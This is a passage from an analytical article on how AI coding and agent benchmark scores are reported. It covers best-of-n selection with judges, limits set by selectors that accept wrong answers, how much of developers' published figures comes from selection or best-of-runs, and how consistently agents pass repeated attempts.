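|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 67.4% | 73.6% | 83.4% | 39% |
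| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 16 | 40.6% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53% |
| GPT-5, OSWorld | 4 | 62.6% | 66.5% | 74.7% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Mini, OSWorld | 4 | 49.8% | 57.0% | 68.2% | 39% |

These selectors achieve about half of the possible gain or less, but they do much better than the one Chen and colleagues tried on Codex-S, which achieved about a sixth.

A higher pass@n doesn't guarantee a higher selected score either. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues drew the four attempts from four different models, pass@4 was 80.5%, the highest of any combination, but the selected score was 68.4%. Four attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 alone had a lower pass@4, 74.5%, but a higher selected score, 69.9%. The weaker models solved some tasks that Opus 4.5 would have failed, but they also added more wrong attempts that the judge could choose by mistake.

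The best result, 72.6%, came from choosing among five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Opus 4.5. It is just above the human score of 72.36% on OSWorld, but someone who runs the GPT-5 agent once should expect 62.6%.

The hidden grader may understate how good the judge is. GPT-5 made ten attempts at each task, and 159 tasks had both correct and incorrect attempts. On those tasks, OSWorld's scripts marked the judge's choice correct 78.4% of the time. The scripts recognize only one predefined solution, and when the researchers inspected the rejected choices by hand, they accepted many of them, which raised the figure to 92.8%. They didn't recheck the choices that the scripts had marked correct, so the figure could only rise.

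Agent S3 can edit a file by writing code or by clicking through menus. In some of the remaining errors, the judge preferred attempts in which the agent edited a file correctly with code, did not detect that the edit had worked, and then overwrote the result through the menus. These attempts produced longer accounts of visible activity than the ones that finished the job in one step.

### The limit set by false acceptances

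*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) analyzes systems that keep generating attempts until a selector, such as a set of tests, accepts one. If the selector sometimes accepts wrong attempts, such a system may score well below 100% even with unlimited attempts.

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. The selector accepts a correct attempt with probability t and an incorrect one with probability f. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both incorrect and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability that an accepted attempt is correct:

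P(correct, given accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula because, after each rejection, the system makes another attempt with the same p, t and f. More attempts make the selector more likely to accept one, but they don't make the accepted attempt more likely to be right.

Suppose a selector accepts correct attempts with probability t = 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability f = 0.3. If each attempt at a task is correct with probability p = 0.6, an accepted attempt is correct with probability 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or 82%. If p = 0.1, that probability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these two kinds of task, pass@1 is 35%. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches 100%, while the selected score levels off at about 53%.

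The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. Acceptance multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 3 here. Reducing f raises this ratio most effectively. Accepting every correct attempt (t = 1) would raise the 82% only to 83%, while cutting f from 0.3 to 0.03 would raise it to 98%, and the 25% on the harder task to 77%.

Stroebl and colleagues tested repeated attempts on short Python problems, including those in HumanEval. They accepted programs that passed the benchmark's standard tests, then graded them with a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the larger set. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. Its standard tests contained only whole numbers, so a program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed. For several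 weaker models, even an unlimited number of attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

More attempts can do harm if submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting nothing. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues describe HumanEval as a mixture of 58% easy tasks, with p = 0.87, and 42% hard ones, with p = 0.13. The standard tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of incorrect ones. If a correct submission earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, a single attempt earns an average of 0.45 points per task. Allowing a second attempt when the tests reject the first adds 0.02. Allowing a third loses 0.01, because almost all the remaining tasks are hard, and an accepted program for a hard task is more likely to be wrong than right. In experiments with four models, the best number of attempts was never more than five when the penalty for a wrong program was four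 times the reward for a correct one.

Judges and critics that rank attempts don't fit the formula exactly. Picking the highest-scoring of n attempts is similar to accepting only attempts above a threshold that rises with n. If the share of correct attempts keeps rising toward the top of the scale, more attempts keep helping. If some kind of wrong attempt gets the highest scores, more attempts raise the chance that one appears and is selected. WebJudge's results on OSWorld look like the second case. They improved slightly at around four attempts, then leveled off and had declined by ten attempts.

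### Evidence that better selectors help

One reply to Stroebl and colleagues is that t and f depend on the selector, and developers can build better selectors. *SWE-World* (2026) provides the clearest evidence. It compared three trained selectors on the same attempts at SWE-bench Verified. The agent scored 55.0% with one attempt. With eight, two older selectors, including a 32B critic from OpenHands, reached 59.4% and 59.6%, while the researchers' own selector reached 68.2%. The new selector predicts a detailed test report for each patch before judging it, whereas the older ones output only a score. The difference of almost nine points comes entirely from the choice of selector, but part of it may reflect the new selector's familiarity with the agent, since both belong to the same project.

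*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also reports good results without running any code. Given a correct and an incorrect patch for the same SWE-bench Verified issue, its method ranks the correct one higher about 83% of the time. This is well above the 67% that Opus 4.5 achieved in the tournaments, but these patches were probably easier to tell apart than two attempts by one model, because they came from a wide range of leaderboard systems built on models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. Some of those systems had already used a selector. Zencoder's, for example, ran four configurations of its agent and had OpenAI's o3 choose the patch.

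Better agents also raise the limit, because they increase p. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 as before, an accepted attempt at a task with p = 0.9 is correct 96% of the time. The gain over a single attempt is only six points, compared with 22 points when p is 0.6.

Stroebl and colleagues' argument still applies to any selector that sometimes accepts wrong solutions, but it is uncertain how much this matters for today's agents. Their experiments covered short programs and tests written by people. They expect model-written tests might do worse, because these can reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones. The *SWE-World* results suggest that the limits of one generation of selectors poorly predict those of the next, though even the *SWE-World* selector remained below pass@8.

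### Copies, side effects and cost

Best-of-n selection requires every attempt to start from the same state and not affect the others. This is easy for a coding agent, which can work in a container and produce a patch that changes nothing until someone applies it. Desktop agents can work in virtual machines copied from a saved snapshot. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that several agents working on a user's live desktop would interfere with one another, and that even separate virtual machines may share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart.

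A selector must also choose before any side effects occur. If ten attempts each email a customer, the customer receives ten emails, whichever attempt the judge selects. Selection therefore works for such a task only if the system can hold back the email until the end or first run the whole task in a realistic copy of the environment. OSWorld runs in virtual machines, and the researchers left out eight of its tasks because those tasks needed access to Google Drive.

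Extra attempts cost money even where copies are easy to make. One attempt at an OSWorld task with GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost $7.20. Judging added only $0.03 per task, plus $0.11 for writing the accounts of what changed. Making ten attempts instead of one solved 7.3 more tasks per hundred, so each additional task solved cost about $90 or more. Selection also added about 11 minutes per task on average, though delays from the model provider inflated this figure.

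Kim and colleagues' full method uses 32 attempts per issue and 27 pairwise comparisons with eight votes each, or 216 votes. Attempts in the second round are shorter because the agent already has notes on the problem. Opus 4.5 averaged 14 steps in that round, compared with 41 in the first. *SWE-Replay* (2026) branches from points in earlier attempts instead of always starting again, which cut the cost of repeated attempts by up to 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified without lowering the success rate.

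A developer could also spend the money on one longer attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised an agent's turn limit from 25 to 150, and its score on SWE-bench Verified reached 61.4%. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists a score of 70.8% for the same agent with eight attempts and a selector. On OSWorld, a single agent did best when the total number of steps was small, because dividing them among several agents left each with too few to finish. Four or ten agents did better once there were enough steps for each of them. These results suggest giving one attempt enough steps to finish before paying for more attempts.

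Augment's vote was simpler than the method behind Anthropic's 70.3% score. In March 2025, the company chose not to develop it further because the extra cost was "not realistic for real-world usage at current model serving costs", and planned to train faster and cheaper agents instead. *EGSS*, a more recent paper by Mao, Lei and colleagues, also identifies the high cost of running many attempts as an obstacle to practical use, along with the lack of a reliable way to choose among them.

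## What developers' published agent scores count as one attempt

Anthropic's 70.3% score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified relied on selecting among multiple attempts at each task. Without selection, the model solved 63.7% of the same tasks, according to Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a summary of Anthropic's releases. Developers usually explain how they ran a benchmark in a note at the end of a launch page. Readers often need that note to tell whether a score describes one attempt, but people tend to quote the score without it.

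### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3%

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, shows the SWE-bench Verified result in a bar chart and refers readers to an appendix for details of the scaffolding.

Both figures cover 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, notes on its page about SWE-bench Verified that developers commonly left out tasks that didn't run reliably on their systems, for example because the tests needed network access. Counting the 11 missing tasks as failures would lower the scores from 63.7% to 62.3% and from 70.3% to 68.8%. Leaving them out therefore added about 1.5 points to each score, compared with the 6.6 points added by selection.

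Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), a research post published the day Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched, describes experiments with parallel test-time compute, in which the model works through a question several times at once and a selector picks one answer. The model scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using a scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 samples. According to the post, parallel scaling "isn't available in our newly-deployed model".

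Customers therefore couldn't buy the system that scored 70.3%. They could buy the model and build their own selector, as Augment did, but Augment scored 65.4%, about five points below Anthropic. Augment used two models and named both in the title of its post.

In May 2025, Anthropic's sales page *The best AI for developers* displayed "70.3%" with the caption "Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads on SWE-bench Verified". The page had no footnote and didn't mention parallel attempts. Its next figure was about tasks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "completed in one pass". A software team reading both figures could reasonably have expected a single attempt to fail on about 30 of every 100 benchmark issues, when the real number was 36 or more.

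At least one news report also presented the selected score as a single-attempt score. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the 70.3% as "averaged over 16 trials", which would make it an unusually careful estimate of pass@1. The article mentions parallel computation for GPQA and for AIME, a mathematics competition, so the omission for SWE-bench was probably a mistake. It compares Claude's 70.3% with 49.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a lead of 21 points that would have been 14 without selection.

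### Anthropic's "high compute" procedure

In May 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The main text gives their SWE-bench Verified scores as 72.5% and 72.7%. An appendix adds "high compute" scores of 79.4% and 80.2% and describes how the company obtained them:

1. The system makes several attempts at each task in parallel.
2. It discards patches that break the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work.
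3. An internal scoring model picks the best of the remaining patches.

Anthropic states that the procedure uses no information from the hidden tests. The results are therefore selected scores, not pass@k scores.

Anthropic doesn't state in the appendix how many attempts the system made. Readers can't infer the number from the size of the gain either, because selectors differ so much. OpenHands' critic produced about as large a gain from five attempts as Kim and colleagues' tournament did from 16. A company copying Anthropic's method wouldn't know whether to budget for five or a hundred times the cost of one attempt.

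Anthropic used the same three steps when it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. This time it stated that the ordinary score, 77.2%, was an average over ten trials. Both that score and the high-compute score of 82.0% used several attempts per task, but the average includes every attempt, even the failures.

| Model | Ordinary score | High-compute score | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
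|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (489 tasks) | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 | 21% |

Comparing scores from different columns can rank models in the wrong order. Sonnet 4's 80.2% is higher than Sonnet 4.5's 77.2%, although the newer model did better on both measures. It can also hide the size of an improvement. The 70.3% on the sales page and the 72.7% in the Claude 4 announcement are only 2.4 points apart, while the ordinary scores differ by nine points.

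These errors are large compared with the gains from one model to the next. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists nine scores that Anthropic reported without parallel selection, from 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Each of the later steps in that series added about 0.5 to 3.7 points, less than selection added to any model in the table. Opus 4.6 without selection scored slightly lower than Sonnet 4.5 had with selection four months earlier.

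Anthropic's ordinary scores also depend on its choices. For the Claude 4 models, it reported whichever result was higher, with or without extended thinking. For Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, it added an instruction to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write tests before starting on the problem. The model scored 78.2% with a larger context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), but Anthropic kept 77.2% as the main score because the larger-window configuration had been implicated in recent service problems. On Terminal-Bench, it averaged runs from different days to reduce the influence of its computing infrastructure, which also makes the attempts less likely to share the same conditions.

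Other testers may get a much lower score. *Claude Sonnet 5*, by the coding-agent vendor Verdent, cites a score of 69.8% for Sonnet 4.5 in an independent test by the evaluation company Vals AI. That is 7.4 points below Anthropic's ordinary score of 77.2%, a larger gap than the 4.8 points that selection added. Differences in harness, prompt and settings probably account for most of the gap. A customer who uses a different harness from Anthropic's may therefore not get 77.2% from one attempt.

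### The dispute over Grok 3

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, drew complaints in February 2025 for comparing its Grok 3 models with a rival on different numbers of attempts. The scores came from AIME 2025. According to Data Phoenix, xAI reported 93.3 for Grok 3 and 90.8 for the smaller Grok 3 mini, using "cons@64" ("consensus at 64"), a majority vote over 64 answers to each question. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, had 86.6.

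With one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and Grok 3 mini scored 82, so voting moved both from below o3-mini to above it. According to LatestLY (2025), an OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart had no 64-answer score for o3-mini. The same report noted that OpenAI had published similar misleading charts, though those compared only its own models.

Voting raised Grok 3's score by 16 points and Grok 3 mini's by about nine, which put Grok 3 ahead with 64 attempts even though it trailed with one. Because the gain varies by model, readers can't work out o3-mini's missing 64-attempt score by adding a typical gain to its 86.6. For a fair comparison, xAI would have needed to run the vote on o3-mini or compare all three models on one attempt.

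These were short mathematical answers, not agent tasks, but the comparison has the same problem as the one in the DeepLearning.AI article, which puts a selected score for Claude beside ordinary scores for its competitors.

Customers can also get a weaker model than a published score suggests for reasons other than selection. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the released o3 scored lower on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, than OpenAI had originally stated. The ARC Prize Foundation said that every released version of o3 used less computing power than the early version it had tested on its own benchmark.

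### Labels on other coding scores

Some companies publish pass@1 and pass@k together. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives pass@1 as the agent's baseline and pass@3 as a measure of what users could gain from a practical number of retries. Pass@3 overstates that gain unless the user can recognize a correct patch without the hidden tests.

Verdent also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through several cloud providers with the same harness, and pass@1 differed by up to 1.2 points. Developers rarely mention this variation, although many customers use models through such providers.

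Mercor publishes pass@1 scores with margins of error for its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE. In Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scores 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 45.3%, plus or minus 6.3. The gap between them is much larger than either margin. The next three models score between 40.8% and 41.5%, with similar margins, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from their order.

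### Scores at the 2026 launches

In 2026 Anthropic made an average over several unselected attempts its standard way of reporting scores. According to Digital Applied (2026), the scores in Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are by default averages over five trials at the highest setting for effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does. Scores for competing models come from their developers' own publications. Agentpedia lists the same five-trial average for SWE-bench Verified, on which Fable 5 scored 95.0%, and a pass@1 averaged over five runs for OSWorld. The comparable SWE-bench Verified score for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore 77.2%, not 82.0%.

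The same document gives a score that reflects a product's limitations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable has extra safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% (R&D World, 2026). In about a fifth of Fable's trials, a safeguard stopped the model and the older Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Fable's score is more useful to most customers because it measures the version they can use.

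By September, even perfect selection among several attempts could have added only three points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI's archived leaderboard put Claude Opus 5 first, at 97.0%, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, both running in the same simple harness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also from September, compares OpenAI's new model with its competitors on several dozen benchmarks. The Next Web (2026) repeated some of the results, including 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Below its tables, OpenAI describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it tested the model at more than one effort setting and reported the best result for each benchmark.

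Reporting the highest score across effort settings can inflate the result even if each run is a fair single attempt. Suppose five settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the five will be about 2.3 points above the true rate on average. The bias shrinks if one setting is clearly better than the others, which is plausible when more effort means more reasoning. Customers can also choose the effort setting, whereas Anthropic's 2025 selector was internal, but they have to choose before seeing how the task turns out.

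OpenAI reported single-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts | Four-attempt score if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

The last column is the upper bound, 1 − (1 − pass@1)^4. Astra comes close to it, so most of its failures were on tasks it could solve on another try. Sol is far below it, so many of its failures were on tasks it could rarely or never solve. Repeated attempts with Astra might be very worthwhile for someone who can check the results, but a single attempt still fails on about one task in eight. OpenAI used 88.0%, the single-attempt score, in the table that compares Astra with other models.

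Scores in such a table may still come from different test setups. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 21.4% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, while Anthropic's own setup gave 24.7%, according to Vellum, an AI software company. For Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI lists the same 52.6% that Anthropic published. Vellum notes standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model in Anthropic's results, so the 3.3-point gap between the two Fable 5 scores could be noise, but Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5 is far too large to be noise.

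Launch announcements also describe individual achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) opens with several: the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These impressive results show that the models can do such work, but they are closer to pass@k with an unknown k than to pass@1, because a list of successes omits any failed attempts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, puts more weight on cost, promising better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Cheaper attempts would make it easier for customers to run several and build their own selectors.

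### Products that make several attempts inside one request

Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy now work on a problem along several lines in parallel before returning one answer. In early 2025, Anthropic could offer this only as a laboratory result. The customer makes one request and receives one result, so the product's pass@1 is the success rate of that result, however many attempts the underlying model made.

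Pass@k for such a product counts each request as one attempt, so if the product makes 16 internal attempts per request, its pass@4 allows the model 64 attempts. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k still apply, with p as the probability that one request succeeds. A customer can compare this product with a model that makes a single attempt to see which solves more tasks, but also needs the price and time per request to judge value fairly.

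A score for the basic model may not apply to the more expensive product. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra Pro on some subscriptions, but the tables on Astra's launch page have no column for it. OpenAI doesn't explain there how Pro differs from Astra, so the published scores are weak evidence about Pro's success rate or how many attempts it makes per answer.

Teams of agents raise the same issue. A team may divide a task into parts rather than attempt the whole task several times independently, but it still uses more computation per request than a single agent. Anthropic reports single-agent and team scores separately on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. R&D World gives scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 alone and 93.3% for a team of agents using it, compared with 84.3% and 88.5% for Opus 4.8.

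GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on the same benchmark, ahead of Mythos 5 working alone but behind the Mythos 5 team. OpenAI's table doesn't include Mythos 5, but it lists Fable 5 at 87.4%, close to Mythos 5's single-agent score. For a customer choosing between a single Astra agent and a Mythos 5 team, the team's score is the relevant one because it measures what one request to the team would deliver. Comparing the models themselves requires single-agent scores.

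### Whether a selected score is a fair headline

The best argument for publishing selected scores is that SWE-bench tests a whole agent, including the software around the model. Anthropic made this point in a post about an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added that other developers had greatly improved results with the same model by changing that software. A selector is part of that software, and if it doesn't use the hidden tests, it works under the same restriction as a customer who has to choose a patch before knowing whether it is right.

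Selected scores also matter to people who forecast AI progress. Before 2025, no published system had reached 80% on SWE-bench Verified at any price. Sonnet 4 then reached 80.2% with a selector, and the cost of repeating such a result was likely to fall. Whether Anthropic sold the selector makes little difference to these forecasts.

Customers couldn't buy the systems behind the high-compute scores. Those systems used a scoring model that Anthropic kept internal and an undisclosed number of attempts, so outsiders could follow the same three steps but couldn't reproduce the result or calculate its cost.

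Anthropic's announcements for Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 handled this fairly well. The Claude 4 announcement used the lower scores in its main text, and both announcements explained the selection in their appendices. I consider Anthropic's sales page for Claude 3.7 Sonnet misleading, even though the information it left out was available elsewhere.

 

A label helps only the readers who see it, and neither the DeepLearning.AI article nor the sales page included one. A developer can avoid this problem by headlining the success rate of the product it sells and placing any selected score next to it, with the number of attempts, the selector and the cost per task. Anthropic's 2025 appendices described the selector in general terms but gave neither the number of attempts nor the cost, so customers couldn't tell how much of Sonnet 4.5's extra 4.8 points they would get for a given budget.

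## What happens when the same agent repeats the same tasks

An agent that runs the same benchmark twice usually gets two slightly different scores, and its results on individual tasks change more than the scores do. *The test your agent never took*, a blog post from the AI evaluation company LayerLens, compares two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified in the same simple harness. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%, a difference of 11 tasks, but the result changed on 53 of the 500 tasks. The better run solved 32 tasks that the other failed and failed 21 that the other solved. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance could easily explain the difference in scores. If the runs had come from two versions of a model, many readers would have interpreted the 2.2-point difference as an improvement.

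### Noise in a single-run score

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this noise with 60,000 attempts. They tested three open models in two harnesses, R2E-Gym and their own minimal nano-agent, with two temperature settings for each model. They ran each of the 12 configurations on SWE-bench Verified ten times. A configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table shows five of the configurations.

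| Model and harness | Temperature | Average of ten runs | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 31.6% | 37.0% |

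The widest gap was 6.0 points, for Devstral-2 at temperature 0. Even at that setting, two runs of the same task typically differed within the first 1% of their length. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent by 11 points. An evaluator who used it to get repeatable results would therefore have measured a much weaker agent, and the results would still have varied between runs.

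The choice of harness affected the success rate far more than random variation between runs did. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a gap that repeated runs in a single harness would not reveal.

A developer could run an agent ten times and publish only the best score, which would raise the reported result without improving the agent. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points, so publishing the best run would add about 2.3 points. Devstral-2's best run at temperature 0 was 2.8 points above its average. A competitor who ran the identical agent once would have about a 10 in 11 chance of getting a lower score, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the highest.

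Unlike best-of-n selection, reporting the best of several runs means choosing a whole run after the hidden grader has scored it, which gives users no benefit. This can also happen by accident, such as when a researcher tries ten prompt changes that have no real effect and publishes the highest score.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a fair comparison needs. To detect a true difference of Δ points when single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ, each agent needs about

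n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

runs. The 2.8 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With σ at 1.5 points, a difference of five points requires two runs per agent, two points requires nine, and one point requires 36. Nine runs of SWE-bench Verified are 4,500 attempts, and the comparison needs as many again for the other agent. Even then, the result applies only to those 500 tasks.

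These models are weak by current standards, and the noise shrinks as scores approach 100%. For an agent with an average score of m on M tasks, the standard deviation of a single-run score is at most √(m(1 − m)/M). At 97% on 500 tasks, that is 0.8 points. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only four tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard. If each score comes from one run, the standard deviation of the difference could be as high as 1.1 points, so the order of the top two may be due to chance. An average over ten runs, such as the one Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5, has about a third of the noise of a single run.

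Noise reaches its maximum only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the maximum standard deviation would be 2.1 points, and the actual one was 1.5. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the gap suggests that the agent was almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail on many tasks. Counting how often it solves each task shows this directly.

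### Success on every attempt

τ-bench produced the first well-known results of this kind in 2024, when GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was less than half its pass@1. *One Success Isn't Reliability* repeats the experiment with 18 models and many more tasks and attempts. Its benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 tasks set in five fictional companies: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and personnel desk. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model, and every attempt started from a fresh copy of the company's records.

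Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one of the hotel tasks. A guest asks for a quiet room, but gives the booking reference and the exact preference only if the agent asks for them. The agent must add the request to the booking and close the support ticket with the right code. The grader compares the database with the correct final state, so it rejects missing, wrong and extra changes but accepts any order of steps that produces that state. On this task and 29 others, a model also checks the agent's last message. Here, it checks for a warning that the hotel can't guarantee the room.

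The table gives results for seven of the models. The column of tasks passed 20 times uses the paper's counts, and the next column divides those counts by 507.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks passed 20 times | As a share of all tasks | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 82 | 16.2% | 22.0% |
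| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 45.6% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 44 | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 70 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

The last two columns should agree. With 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks that the agent passed all 20 times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a biased shortcut, raising each task's success rate to the power of 20. A task with 19 successes then counts as 36% of a success instead of zero. This adds the equivalent of almost 16 tasks to GPT-5.2's result. Grok-4.3 has a published pass^20 of 0.72%, although it did not pass any task all 20 times.

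The paper defends the shortcut by arguing that the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. This argument is weak when k is 20, because a task with ten successes adds only about one millionth of a success under the shortcut. Almost all of the difference therefore comes from tasks that the agent nearly always passes.

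Claude Opus 5 is an exception because its published figure matches its exact count of perfect tasks, those it completed on every attempt, which was 241 of 507. The researchers seem to have calculated its figure differently from the rest. The published column therefore understates its lead over every other model. It also puts Kimi-K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although Kimi-K3 had 68 perfect tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 had 70. Microsoft used exact counts in its August post and gave GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 25.25%. The paper later gave 30.62% because it used a different formula, although the number of perfect tasks was still 128.

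Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, about 58%, but Astra's results are much more consistent when it repeats a task. Astra passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time and had mixed results on the other 129. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks and failed only 31 every time. Past results on a given task would therefore predict Astra's next outcome much better than Kimi-K3's.

Passing a task on all 20 attempts can still be luck, since an agent with an 86% chance of success on each attempt would do it in about one of every 20 such evaluations. Most of the models accessed through an API were limited to 4,096 tokens per response and ran at medium reasoning effort, so the newest models might do better with more room to reason.

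### Where the failures lie

If every task were equally hard for an agent, its pass@k and pass^k could be calculated from pass@1 alone, but the measured scores are far from those values. In the table, k is 5 for the two SWE-bench Verified agents and 20 for the two ThinkingBox-Bench agents, with pass^20 taken from the exact counts.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@k | pass@k if tasks were equally hard | pass^k | pass^k if tasks were equally hard |
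|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | almost 100% | 13.4% | below 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | almost 100% | 47.5% | 0.03% |

Each agent's failures are concentrated on certain tasks, so a low pass^k doesn't mean that the outcome of every task is unpredictable. Of these four agents, Claude Opus 5 comes closest to always passing or always failing each task, but it still passed some attempts and failed others on 160 tasks.

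A more direct comparison is the share of each agent's failures that come from tasks it never passed. This share is about 70% for Astra, 62% for Claude Opus 5, 26% for GPT-5.4 and 14% for Kimi-K3. For Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, it is half, from the 73 issues that it failed in all 16 attempts. Trying again after a failure would therefore often help Kimi-K3 and seldom help Astra, provided that someone notices the failure.

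Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* argues that retries don't help at all. Toloka, a data company that helped build ThinkingBox-Bench, bases its claims on 75,000 graded attempts. It says that when leading models get a business task wrong, they give the same wrong answer on a retry, and models from rival companies fail the task in the same way. It believes the agents don't understand what counts as correct under a particular company's policy.

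The results for Astra and Claude Opus 5 partly support this, since most of their failures repeat. But Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the tasks at least once, so it must have passed at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed and at least 116 of the 147 that Astra never passed. Current agents can therefore pass most of the tasks that the more consistent models never passed, though Kimi-K3 may have passed some of them only once or twice in 20 attempts.

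This may be because a consistent agent settles on one reading of a policy and follows it every time. If that reading is wrong, the agent fails all 20 attempts, while a more erratic agent sometimes chooses the right one by chance. Comparing both models' actions on those 75 tasks would test this.

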